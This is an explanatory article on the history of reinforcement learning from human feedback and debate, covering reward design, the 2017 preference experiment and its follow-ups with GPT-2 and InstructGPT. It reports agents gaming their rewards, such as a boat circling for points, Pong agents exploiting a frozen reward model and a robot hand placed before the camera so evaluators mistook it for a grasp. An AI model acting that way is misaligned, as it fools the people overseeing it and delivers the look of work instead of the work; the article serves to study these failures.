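# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and AI safety via debate: two early safety techniques and the problems they left open

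## Goals that cannot be written down and work that people cannot check

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and AI safety via debate are two methods of training AI systems under human supervision. In RLHF, people judge what a system does, and training pushes the system toward the behaviour they prefer. In debate, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the argument will expose mistakes the judge would have missed alone. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind published the experiment that brought RLHF to modern neural networks. Three people at OpenAI proposed debate a year later.

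Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. According to the podcast AXRP (2021), he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and later ran OpenAI's team on aligning language models, or getting them to do what people want. Amodei moved from the research group Google Brain to OpenAI during 2016 and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Jan Leike worked on the 2017 experiment while at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, at OpenAI, was the lead author of the debate paper. The British government hired Irving in 2023, and the American government hired Christiano in 2024.

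### Training by reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and scoring the results. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might work on a floor of two tiles, both dirty. At each step it observes its surroundings and takes one of four actions: suck up dirt, move to the other tile, wait, or empty its bin onto the floor. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After every step, the designer's formula computes a numerical reward, here one point if the robot picked up dirt and zero otherwise. Training starts with a more or less random policy, runs it many times, and adjusts it so that actions that led to higher total reward become more common, without ever telling the robot how to clean.

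In symbols, a policy π has the value

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is an average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the policy with the largest J. Whatever the designer wants from the robot has to get into r somehow, because r is all that the training procedure works from.

Suppose the robot runs for ten steps, and we ignore the discount γ. If it cleans one tile, moves, cleans the other and then waits, it earns two points. If it keeps sucking up dirt and emptying its bin back onto the floor, it earns five, which is the maximum because at least one step has to pass between pickups. The policy that never finishes cleaning is therefore optimal under the designer's formula, and better training would only find it sooner.

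### The boat that did not finish the race

Jack Clark and Amodei described a very similar case at OpenAI in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It involved CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced closely enough, and put the game into an internal set of tests.

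The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It never needed to finish the race, and it scored 20 percent higher than human players on average.

DeepMind (2020) later diagnosed the problem in CoastRunners. The points for targets are a shaping reward, a bonus given along the way because an agent learns slowly if the only reward comes at the end. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each bonus measures a change in progress, so the bonuses roughly cancel out when the agent goes in a circle. The points in CoastRunners were not potential-based.

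Scoring well on the reward without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had described the problem a few months before the boat example, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can shut its eyes. If it is rewarded for using bleach, because good cleaning tends to involve a lot of bleach, it can get a high reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an instance of Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A robot with enough freedom of action could also tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward. The paper also cites a real case, in which an evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal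 of a nearby PC.

Writing rewards more carefully may not prevent these failures. Amodei and colleagues argued that the failures had common causes that careful designers also face (imperfect sensors, proxies that break down under optimization, and complicated software). There is also a mathematical reason for doubt. A written reward is hackable if some change of policy raises it while lowering the intended reward. The 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that when every policy is available, including those that act partly at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can avoid this only if one of them is constant and therefore useless. This is a worst-case result, since training does not visit every possible policy, and the paper also proves that useful unhackable pairs always exist for a finite list of policies. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee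 that careful design will prevent hacking, but it does not show how often hacking will occur.

### Good behaviour that people can recognise

For many tasks, it is hard even to begin writing a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to calculate from camera pixels and joint angles whether an egg is well scrambled.

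A backflip is simpler, and there somebody did try. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward that would get a simulated one-legged robot to flip backwards, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) prints the result:

reward = backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward drift)

The formula made the robot flip, but OpenAI judged the result much less elegant than a flip trained from human judgements. A programmer cannot work out from the word "backflip" that height should have a weight of 0.3, or that the formula should include joint effort at all. Yet almost anyone shown two short clips could pick the better flip.

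When nobody can write a formula for a goal, a person can sometimes demonstrate the task instead. The machine then either copies the person (imitation learning) or infers what reward the person seems to be pursuing and trains on that (inverse reinforcement learning). Both methods need a person who can do the task, and no person can show a one-legged machine how to flip. Christiano and colleagues wanted to handle tasks where people can only "recognize" the behaviour they want. People have a standard in mind for such tasks, and RLHF addressed the problem of getting that standard into the training process.

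In principle, a person could train an agent toward a goal that cannot be written down by scoring everything the agent does. This was impractical because agents at the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience to learn a task, and a person would have had to watch all of it. In 2017, researchers instead trained a second network to predict the human judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

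### Scalable oversight, and work too hard to judge

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* includes "scalable oversight" among its five research problems, and defines it as getting safe behaviour when the true objective takes too much effort to evaluate often. Its example is a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside. People could check the robot's choices by asking everyone in the office whether they have lost anything, but they can't do this after every sweep of the floor. The ideal reward might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. Training has to rely on something easier to check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor, which leaves room for reward hacking that a thorough inspection would catch.

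Their main suggestion was to let the agent see its true reward only occasionally and learn to predict it the rest of the time. They proposed starting with very simple control tasks, showing the reward on a random tenth of the attempts and checking whether the agent learned nearly as well as if it had seen them all. Next would come Atari games, and eventually tasks where a person supplied the few rewards directly. The 2017 experiment, whose authors included Christiano and Amodei, looks a lot like that last step. Presenting the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. Studying problems that could be tested in an Atari game was part of the effort to make it more concrete.

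All of this assumes that a thorough evaluation gives the right answer. A few hours of inspection will show whether an office is clean, but may not show whether a long proof is correct or whether a large program has a hidden security hole. If a system knows much more than its supervisors, even unlimited unaided inspection might not be enough. Researchers have since come to use "scalable oversight" mostly to mean methods for supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably judge unaided. RLHF is a form of scalable oversight in the 2016 sense, because it trains a system with relatively little human judgement, but not in this later sense, because a network that predicts human judgements will predict the mistaken ones too.

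Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sorted tasks by whether people can perform or check them. People can perform some tasks themselves, such as labelling a picture, and a machine can learn these by copying them. Other tasks, such as the backflip, are ones people cannot perform but can assess from the result. They compared this difference to the one in computer science between problems whose answers are easy to compute and problems whose answers are only easy to check. In a third kind of task, a person cannot tell whether the finished answer is right, even with an explanation, perhaps because the flaw is too subtle. In their example from the board game Go, only a player about as strong as the program AlphaZero can judge a move it recommends. They proposed debate for this third kind of task, with a second system trained to point out the flaw that the judge cannot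 find.

### Learning from ratings and rankings before 2017

Roboticists had the idea of training a machine on human opinions of its behaviour years before OpenAI, and for much the same reason. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) designed *APRIL* with swarms of robots in mind. The user wants a pattern in the whole swarm, but can neither write a reward for an individual robot nor drive one through its part. The user can still say which attempt looked better. The algorithm shows a new behaviour, asks the user to rank it against the best so far, and fits a score to all the rankings. The score is a weighted sum of simple features, each the share of time the robot spent in a certain kind of situation. To save the user's time, the algorithm chooses the next behaviour to show based on the expected gain from the answer. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two standard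 test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and treating cancer in a simulation.

In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues taught a real robot arm to grasp. Engineers had devised many formulas for a stable grasp, but these produced worse grasps than the robot learned when a person guided its arm by hand. So the researchers had an expert rate the robot's attempts. They preferred numerical ratings to rankings because a comparison of two attempts carries only one bit of information, while psychological experiments suggested that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a simple stimulus. People's ratings are noisy, so the robot learned a statistical model that estimated both the reward and the uncertainty of that estimate, and it asked the expert only when the uncertainty was large compared with the noise. The robot could also use a reward learned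 for grasping a box to learn to grasp a pestle. Christiano and colleagues later asked for comparisons instead, which they found easier for people to give in some domains.

These systems were small in scale. Christiano and colleagues noted that Akrour's group had earlier worked on continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and on small discrete tasks, where a simple weighted sum could represent the reward. Some other methods learned only while a person was giving feedback, which is infeasible for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of play to master. In 2016 it was an open question whether any of these methods would work with deep neural networks.

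Christiano had a different reason for turning to human judgement. He worried about machines much more capable than their owners. In December 2014 he described an agent, Arthur, that pursues no goal of its own. Arthur estimates how highly a person, Hugh, would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such agents approval-directed, and he expected their failures to be milder than those of agents with goals. A capable machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the people who might correct it, but if Hugh rates carelessly one day, Arthur does mediocre work and somebody notices.

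Because Arthur does only what looks good to Hugh, his decisions can be no better than Hugh's ability to judge them. In chess, he would play the moves Hugh likes, which may lose. To address this, Christiano proposed improving the judge along with the machine. The process would start with a simple agent and an ordinary person, who would then consult the agents already trained when rating the next one. By March 2017 he had developed this into a proposal he called amplification, which answers hard questions by splitting them into parts that a person with AI help can handle.

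Christiano argued in 2016 that even a judge smarter than the agent may be unable to check its work. Suppose an agent is asked to draw an original picture and instead copies an existing one with small changes. It needs only one picture to copy, but detecting the copying could require comparing the result with every existing picture. The agent therefore has information about its work that the judge has no practical way to get. Christiano considered training the agent to provide that information by pointing out similarities between its drawing and the pictures it had learned from. But the agent is also trained to get a high rating, and an honest account of where the drawing came from will sometimes lower that rating.

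## The 2017 experiment that learned a reward from human comparisons

The 2017 experiment used only tasks that people can judge by watching, and did not try to solve this problem. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether a few hours of human feedback could guide a deep neural network during hundreds of hours of practice. The other authors were Tom Brown at OpenAI and Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind.

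*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) gives safety as a reason for the work. Its introduction connects the difficulty of writing rewards to worries about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and describes communicating people's actual objectives to agents as a significant step toward addressing those worries. OpenAI had already listed human feedback as one possible remedy when it described the boat that went in circles. *Gathering human feedback* (2017), published when OpenAI released code for the method two months after the paper, again called the technique a step towards safe AI systems and added that it was useful for any reinforcement learning problem whose reward is hard to specify. Christiano gave a longer account of his motives in 2023.

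### Three processes at once

The system contains two neural networks, the policy and a reward model. The reward model takes in what the agent observes and does at a given step and puts out a number, the predicted reward. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system takes pairs of short clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one.
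3. A training procedure fits the reward model to the choices people have made so far, and the updated model supplies the rewards for the first process.

The policy moved at random at first, so the earliest comparisons were between clips of random movement. A quarter of the simulated robots' comparisons came from this stage, as did 500 of the Atari agents' 5,500. Comparisons then became less frequent but continued throughout training, because the agent reached new situations as it improved, and these were not in the reward model's training data.

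Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and a comparison took three to five seconds on average. The person could choose the left clip, choose the right clip, call a tie, or answer "can't tell". The system discarded pairs marked "can't tell". Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. The instructions told them to "select the one in which better things happen" and to consider only what they saw in the clip. For the Atari games, they were told to play the game for five minutes first. They also had a short guide to each task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the better clip was the one where the robot's centre moved further to the right, with height as the tiebreaker.

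The researchers also had to hide other clues about the task. For example, simulators often end an attempt when a robot falls over, and this can teach an agent that falling is bad without any human feedback. The researchers removed such endings and covered the score display in the Atari games with a black rectangle.

### From choices to a reward

People's answers only rank one clip above another, while reinforcement learning needs a number at every step. To get from one to the other, Christiano and colleagues treated the predicted reward as a hidden score that explains the choices. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A, and R(B) the same for clip B. The probability that a person prefers A is then

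P(A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

where exp x means e to the power x. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving each player's chance of winning.

Training looks for the reward model that makes the actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for one comparison is

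loss = −[μ(A) ln P(A) + μ(B) ln P(B)]

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, and the reverse if the person chose B. Both are one half for a tie. The total loss is the sum over all the comparisons.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. Then exp 2.0 is 7.39 and exp 1.0 is 2.72, so P(A) is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, it is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. In both cases, training adjusts the network to make the person's answer more likely next time. The push on the two sums is proportional to the probability the model gave to the answer the person did not choose, so it is almost three times as large if the person chooses B (0.73) as if they choose A (0.27).

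Sums of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same probabilities, because only the difference matters. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and the researchers rescaled the output to a standard average and spread before training the policy on it. The formula also does not depend on when things happen within a clip, so a good moment at the start counts as much as one at the end.

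People compare whole clips rather than label individual steps. An Atari clip has 25 steps, and one comparison isn't enough to tell which of them made the clip better. But the same network scores every step of every clip, so it has to find features that explain thousands of comparisons together. In Pong, for example, people will tend to prefer clips where the ball gets past the opponent's paddle, and the easiest way for the network to fit those answers is to give a high reward to the frames where this happens. Frames that usually come shortly before the agent scores can get a high reward too.

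Researchers still use the same formula and loss. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) use them to train simulated robots for several teachers who want different things, and they fit a separate reward model to each teacher.

### Careless answers and doubtful pairs

If the sums for two clips differ by 10, the basic formula gives a person about a 1 in 22,000 chance of choosing the worse clip. Contractors will press the wrong key more often than that, and a single slip would have a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which means replacing P with 0.9P + 0.05. When the sums differ by 1, this only lowers the prediction from 73 to 71 percent, but when they differ by 10, it reduces the loss from a slip to about 3.

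They also trained three reward models instead of one. Each model learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the policy's reward was the average of the three after rescaling. The researchers used disagreement between the models to choose new questions, since it presumably meant that the existing comparisons didn't provide enough information. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and sent people the pairs on which the models disagreed most.

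This way of choosing clips had mixed results, though the rest of the method works with or without it. The researchers called it a crude approximation and found that it did worse than choosing pairs at random on some tasks. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up at DeepMind and OpenAI, went back to random choice because the ensemble brought no improvement and slowed training. Clarke (2019) tested several explanations in an Oxford master's thesis, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, and found that whether choosing clips helped depended on how many comparisons a task needed and how often the agent happened to do something informative. *B-Pref* (2021) then reported that picking uncertain pairs beat the alternatives on its benchmark, while Adikari and colleagues got only a modest gain from it and sample at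 random.

### Robots and Atari games

Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function. The researchers hid it from the agents that learned from human comparisons and used it only to measure how well those agents did. Having a known reward also let them train two other groups for comparison, one on the true reward and one on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

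The experiment included eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a four-legged "Ant" walk or keeping a pendulum upright. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight, although its results varied more between runs. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on Ant, where they were clearly better. People were following instructions to prefer clips where the robot stood upright, and this preference helped the learner more than the official reward's bonus for staying upright.

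With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is strange, since the comparisons contain nothing that isn't in the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggested that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the conference version, they added that differences in reward scale or exploration settings might be responsible. One of the three conference reviewers found the explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The same reviewer found the contribution rather incremental, and another called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. The researchers agreed that the basic approach was old, but claimed to have scaled it up to deep networks and much more complex behaviour.

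The Atari games were harder. Here people made 5,500 comparisons per game, and the results varied a lot across the seven games:

- In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic comparisons were enough to match or come close to training on the real score.
- In Seaquest and Qbert, synthetic comparisons got near that level eventually, but more slowly.
- In Space Invaders and Breakout they never got there, though the agent did improve a good deal.
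- In Enduro, a driving game, human comparisons beat the standard algorithm trained on the real score. That algorithm rarely passes another car by accident and so has little to learn from, whereas people gave credit for any progress toward passing one.

In most games, human comparisons did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, often performing like 40 percent fewer synthetic comparisons. The clear failure was Qbert, where the agent trained on human comparisons never learned to finish the first level, perhaps because very short clips of the game are confusing. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put it more bluntly than the paper, writing in *Learning through human feedback* that the system failed to work at all in Qbert and Breakout.

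Small differences between the results from human and synthetic labels do not mean much. Each synthetic curve averages three or five runs, but each human curve is a single run, and for two of the robot tasks an author gave the feedback because time was short. Single runs of such systems are unreliable. Rahtz (2018), in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, describes rebuilding the system as a side project, which took eight months instead of the planned three. Near the end of the project, Rahtz reran settings that had already worked on the simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, and they succeeded only one time in three.

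The benefits of human shaping are also less certain than Ant and Enduro suggest. Ibarz and colleagues found human labels better than synthetic ones in only one of nine games, and clearly worse in three. Their contractors tried to help by preferring clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a certain direction, but this tendency created what the researchers called "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless movement.

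### How much people had to watch

Published figures differ on how much human feedback the experiment used. Christiano and colleagues put it at less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment in both the preprint and the conference paper, but at about 0.1 percent in the abstract on the conference's website. Leike and colleagues also used the 0.1 percent figure. The details in the paper's appendix support the figure of less than 1 percent. For an Atari game, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, or 275,000 steps in total, and the agent trained for 50 million steps. The clips were therefore equal to 0.55 percent of the training steps, or about five hours of video compared with more than 900 hours of play.

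At that level, labelling was no longer the main obstacle. The researchers estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. Leike and colleagues, however, wrote in their announcement that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task was still too many for real-world problems.

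### The backflip and other new behaviours

The method was meant to train behaviour for which no score exists, and matching existing scores was only a test of it. The researchers tried three examples of such behaviour. They taught Hopper to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, with about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. In the same period the agent went through about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI. (If each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, as in the other robot experiments, the person saw roughly 1 percent of this.) A two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, a driving game that gives points for overtaking other cars, about 1,300 comparisons trained a car to stay level with them instead. It did so for much of the time but did worse when the background changed.

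The evidence for these three behaviours is weaker than for the benchmarks, because the authors gave all the feedback themselves and had no true reward to measure the results against. They could only show videos, although anyone can see from these whether a robot is doing a backflip.

### Taking the method apart

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers ran an ablation study, repeating the experiment with one part changed at a time. They used synthetic comparisons, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each game. The paper plots the runs with a single reward model and with less regularization (a standard guard against overfitting) but does not discuss them.

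One variation replaced comparisons with scores, so the reward model learned from the true total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse, even though a number contains more information than a choice. The reason is probably that rewards in those tasks vary widely in size and are hard to predict exactly. On Atari, where the system used only the sign of each reward, neither kind of feedback was consistently better. People gave comparisons more consistently than scores, so it helped that using comparisons did not hurt learning much.

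The researchers also tried comparing single frames instead of clips, but only on the robot tasks. A single frame gives the reward model much less information than a clip, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. Very short clips saved little time, because people needed a moment to understand what was happening in any clip. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time started to grow in proportion to clip length.

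The most important change was to collect all the comparisons at the beginning rather than throughout training. The reward model was then trained only on the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. As the policy improved, it reached situations where the reward model's predictions were unreliable, and training pushed it toward behaviour whose reward was overestimated. In Pong, some agents trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Leike and colleagues described this as reward hacking of a learned reward.

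When people keep answering questions during training, they soon see the endless rallies and can mark them down. Ibarz and colleagues tested this more thoroughly by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them from scratch. The frozen models did not significantly improve learning in any of the nine games. In three of them (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. The researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. Later work on language models measured how quality changes as a policy is optimized further against a fixed reward model.

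Both experiments support the view that a learned reward stays accurate only near the behaviour that people have judged. They also suggest that keeping people involved while the agent learns can remedy this, at least for Atari games. The remedy depends on people recognising bad behaviour when they see it.

### The hand that seemed to grasp

In one of OpenAI's experiments, people compared video clips from a single camera to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, which the people judging mistook for a grasp. OpenAI described this as a policy that tricks the evaluators, though the agent didn't need any concept of an evaluator to learn it. Some clips happened to look like a grasp, people preferred them, and training made such clips more common.

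The reward model correctly predicted that people would prefer those clips of the hand, and the policy learned to produce what they approved of. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) accordingly lists the case as an error in the human feedback. More comparisons from the same camera would only have made the reward model more confident that hovering in front of the object was good, whereas in the Pong rallies more comparisons would have corrected its mistaken predictions of what people would prefer.

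OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easy to judge. People could then tell whether the hand was holding the object or was merely in front of it. OpenAI concluded that the method can be only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct.

The fix worked because the judges lacked only one simple piece of information, and the researchers knew what it was. The researchers also knew that the hand was empty, but people supervising work they cannot check may not know that anything is wrong.

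## How RLHF moved from games to language models

The people who misjudged the robot hand could only watch it and couldn't ask the agent whether it was holding anything. In September 2019, OpenAI researchers reported using RLHF on a language model, which could at least produce words. The researchers included Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who had proposed debate a year earlier.

### Why a safety team wanted language models

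Debate and amplification both depend on systems that can argue or answer in words, which an agent trained to steer a boat or move a simulated leg cannot do. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave as their safety reason for turning to text that both proposals require people and models to communicate, and "natural language is how humans communicate complex ideas". They thought the language models of the time were probably not ready for either proposal in full, and called their work a step in that direction.

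*Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, adds that learning rewards for language makes it possible to train on criteria such as "don't lie", which has no equivalent in Pong.

The researchers also wanted better language models. Much of the earlier work had trained text systems on automatic scores. ROUGE, a common score for summaries, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. But a summary that swaps two people's names can share nearly all of its words with a good one and still be false.

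### Four tasks for GPT-2

A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process produces writing. During pretraining, the model learns these probabilities by predicting text from the internet. OpenAI used a version of its GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

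A language model is already a policy, since it turns the text so far into a choice of next token. GPT-2 could write passable English before it received any human feedback, whereas the simulated robots had started with random movement. The reward model also had to process language, so it started as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that gave one score to a whole text. People picked the best of four texts instead of the better of two, which made more use of the time they spent reading the prompt. The preference formula from 2017 extends to four options by including all four scores in the denominator.

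Two of the tasks were about style. The model continued an excerpt from a book for 24 tokens, and labellers chose the happiest continuation in one task and the most vividly descriptive in the other. After 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the new model's continuations to the old one's 88 percent of the time for happiness and 86 percent for description. Collecting 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a model on automatic scores from a program that had learned to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices 77 percent of the time.

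### The penalty for moving away from the original model

Without a further restriction, training for a high score ruins the writing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on the Amazon score alone, one of its continuations included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

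Here x is the prompt, y is the text that follows it, and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained writes y after x, and ρ(y|x) is the same probability for the original language model. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the reward model gives a sensible continuation a score of 2.0. The original model would write it once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy once in 50, so the ratio is 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.0, so the reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.7. Suppose also that a string of cheerful nonsense scores 3.0. The original model would produce it once in a trillion attempts, but the new policy has drifted so far that it does so once in ten. The ratio is 100 billion, its logarithm is 25.3, and the reward is 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5. The sensible text therefore gets the higher reward despite its lower score.

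The logarithm's average over everything the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero only if the two models behave identically. For the style tasks, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a target of 10 units for happiness and 6 for description. At 10 units, a typical text from the policy is about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) as likely under the policy as under the original model, so the penalty still allows large changes.

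The penalty discourages the policy from producing texts very different from the original model's. The reward model learned from texts similar to the original model's, so its scores may be wrong for very different ones, much as the frozen reward models in Pong were wrong about situations their training had not covered. The penalty also keeps the policy from settling on a few high-scoring texts. In the style tasks, it also had to keep the writing coherent and on topic, because the researchers asked people to judge only the style.

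Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this reward:

π*(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Ideal training multiplies the probability of each text the original model might write by a factor that depends on the text's score. If two texts were equally likely at first and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. If the reward model ranks the two texts in the wrong order, training favours the worse one by the same factor, and the penalty can limit the damage but cannot correct the score.

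*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) later measured how reward changed with divergence in Anthropic's models. Reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the divergence.

### Summaries that copied

The other two tasks were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. For each, OpenAI collected 60,000 four-way comparisons, continuing to collect them as the model changed. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time for Reddit and 84 percent for news.

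The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did in 71 percent of cases for Reddit and 98 percent for the news. It showed some skill in choosing them, often copying an article's opening words but almost never when the article began with filler such as "hi" or "okay". Still, labellers slightly preferred a program that always copied the first three sentences to the model.

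Sentences copied from an article usually stay true. The researchers checked 30 news summaries and 30 Reddit summaries from each model, and found that 29 of the copying model's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human summaries, the counts were 19 and 8, often because it mixed up names or joined sentences that did not belong together. The instructions told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and did not mention copying, so a model that copied was partly doing what OpenAI had asked.

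This does not explain why labellers preferred copies to the human summaries, which the researchers thought were accurate and captured the overall message better. The researchers attributed the preference to labellers wanting to work quickly, since checking whether a summary is a copy is much faster than checking whether it is good. Two of the researchers agreed on which of four Reddit summaries was best 61 percent of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only 38 percent of the time. Random choice would give 25 percent. As with the robot hand, the reward model had learned people's choices well enough, but the choices themselves were poor, this time even though the judges had all the information they needed.

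### The night the reward changed sign

In one of the style runs, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the kind of text people had rated lowest. OpenAI notes that this mistake would usually produce incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model kept writing natural English even as training pushed it toward the worst possible rating. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the model soon wrote only those, however innocent the opening was.

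The researchers were asleep and noticed the mistake only when training had finished. The labellers were reading the output but could not stop the run, so Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving them something like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt a production line. The accident also shows how much a reward model learns about what people dislike, because one wrong sign could not otherwise have produced the "maximally bad output" described in the paper.

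### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Ziegler and colleagues blamed the copying mainly on the quality of their data. Because they collected comparisons during training, labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and they often found out that a labeller was careless only after the reward model had learned from that labeller's answers. They planned to collect labels in large batches instead.

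In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and others at OpenAI returned to the Reddit posts with larger models. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes the same method as before, with an extra step at the start to train a first summarizing model. Labellers compared two summaries of the same post, which was still a matter of opinion. Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

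People preferred the resulting summaries to those Reddit users had written and to those of much larger models trained only to imitate human summaries. They also preferred summaries from a model trained on the learned reward to summaries from one trained on ROUGE.

OpenAI then had the models summarise news articles, although all the human feedback had been on summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers rated these summaries from 1 to 7 and scored them nearly as high as the human-written ones. After the researchers corrected for length, since a longer summary can hold more, the model with 6.7 billion parameters scored higher than the human-written summaries. These ratings still measure what labellers prefer, but they are better evidence than the 96 percent result from 2019. A preference for copying cannot easily explain why people ranked the model's Reddit summaries above those written by humans and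 other models, and also liked its news summaries.

### InstructGPT

By 2022 OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, and customers were using it for everything from advertisements to homework help. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next token on a web page, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Given a question about a piece of code, it might continue with a list of multiple-choice answers, because web pages often look like that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to change this and called the resulting models InstructGPT. Christiano and Leike were among the authors. The training had three stages:

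1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from all of them.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trained the model from the first stage to score well on the reward model. This used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. The KL penalty held the policy close to the model from the first stage.

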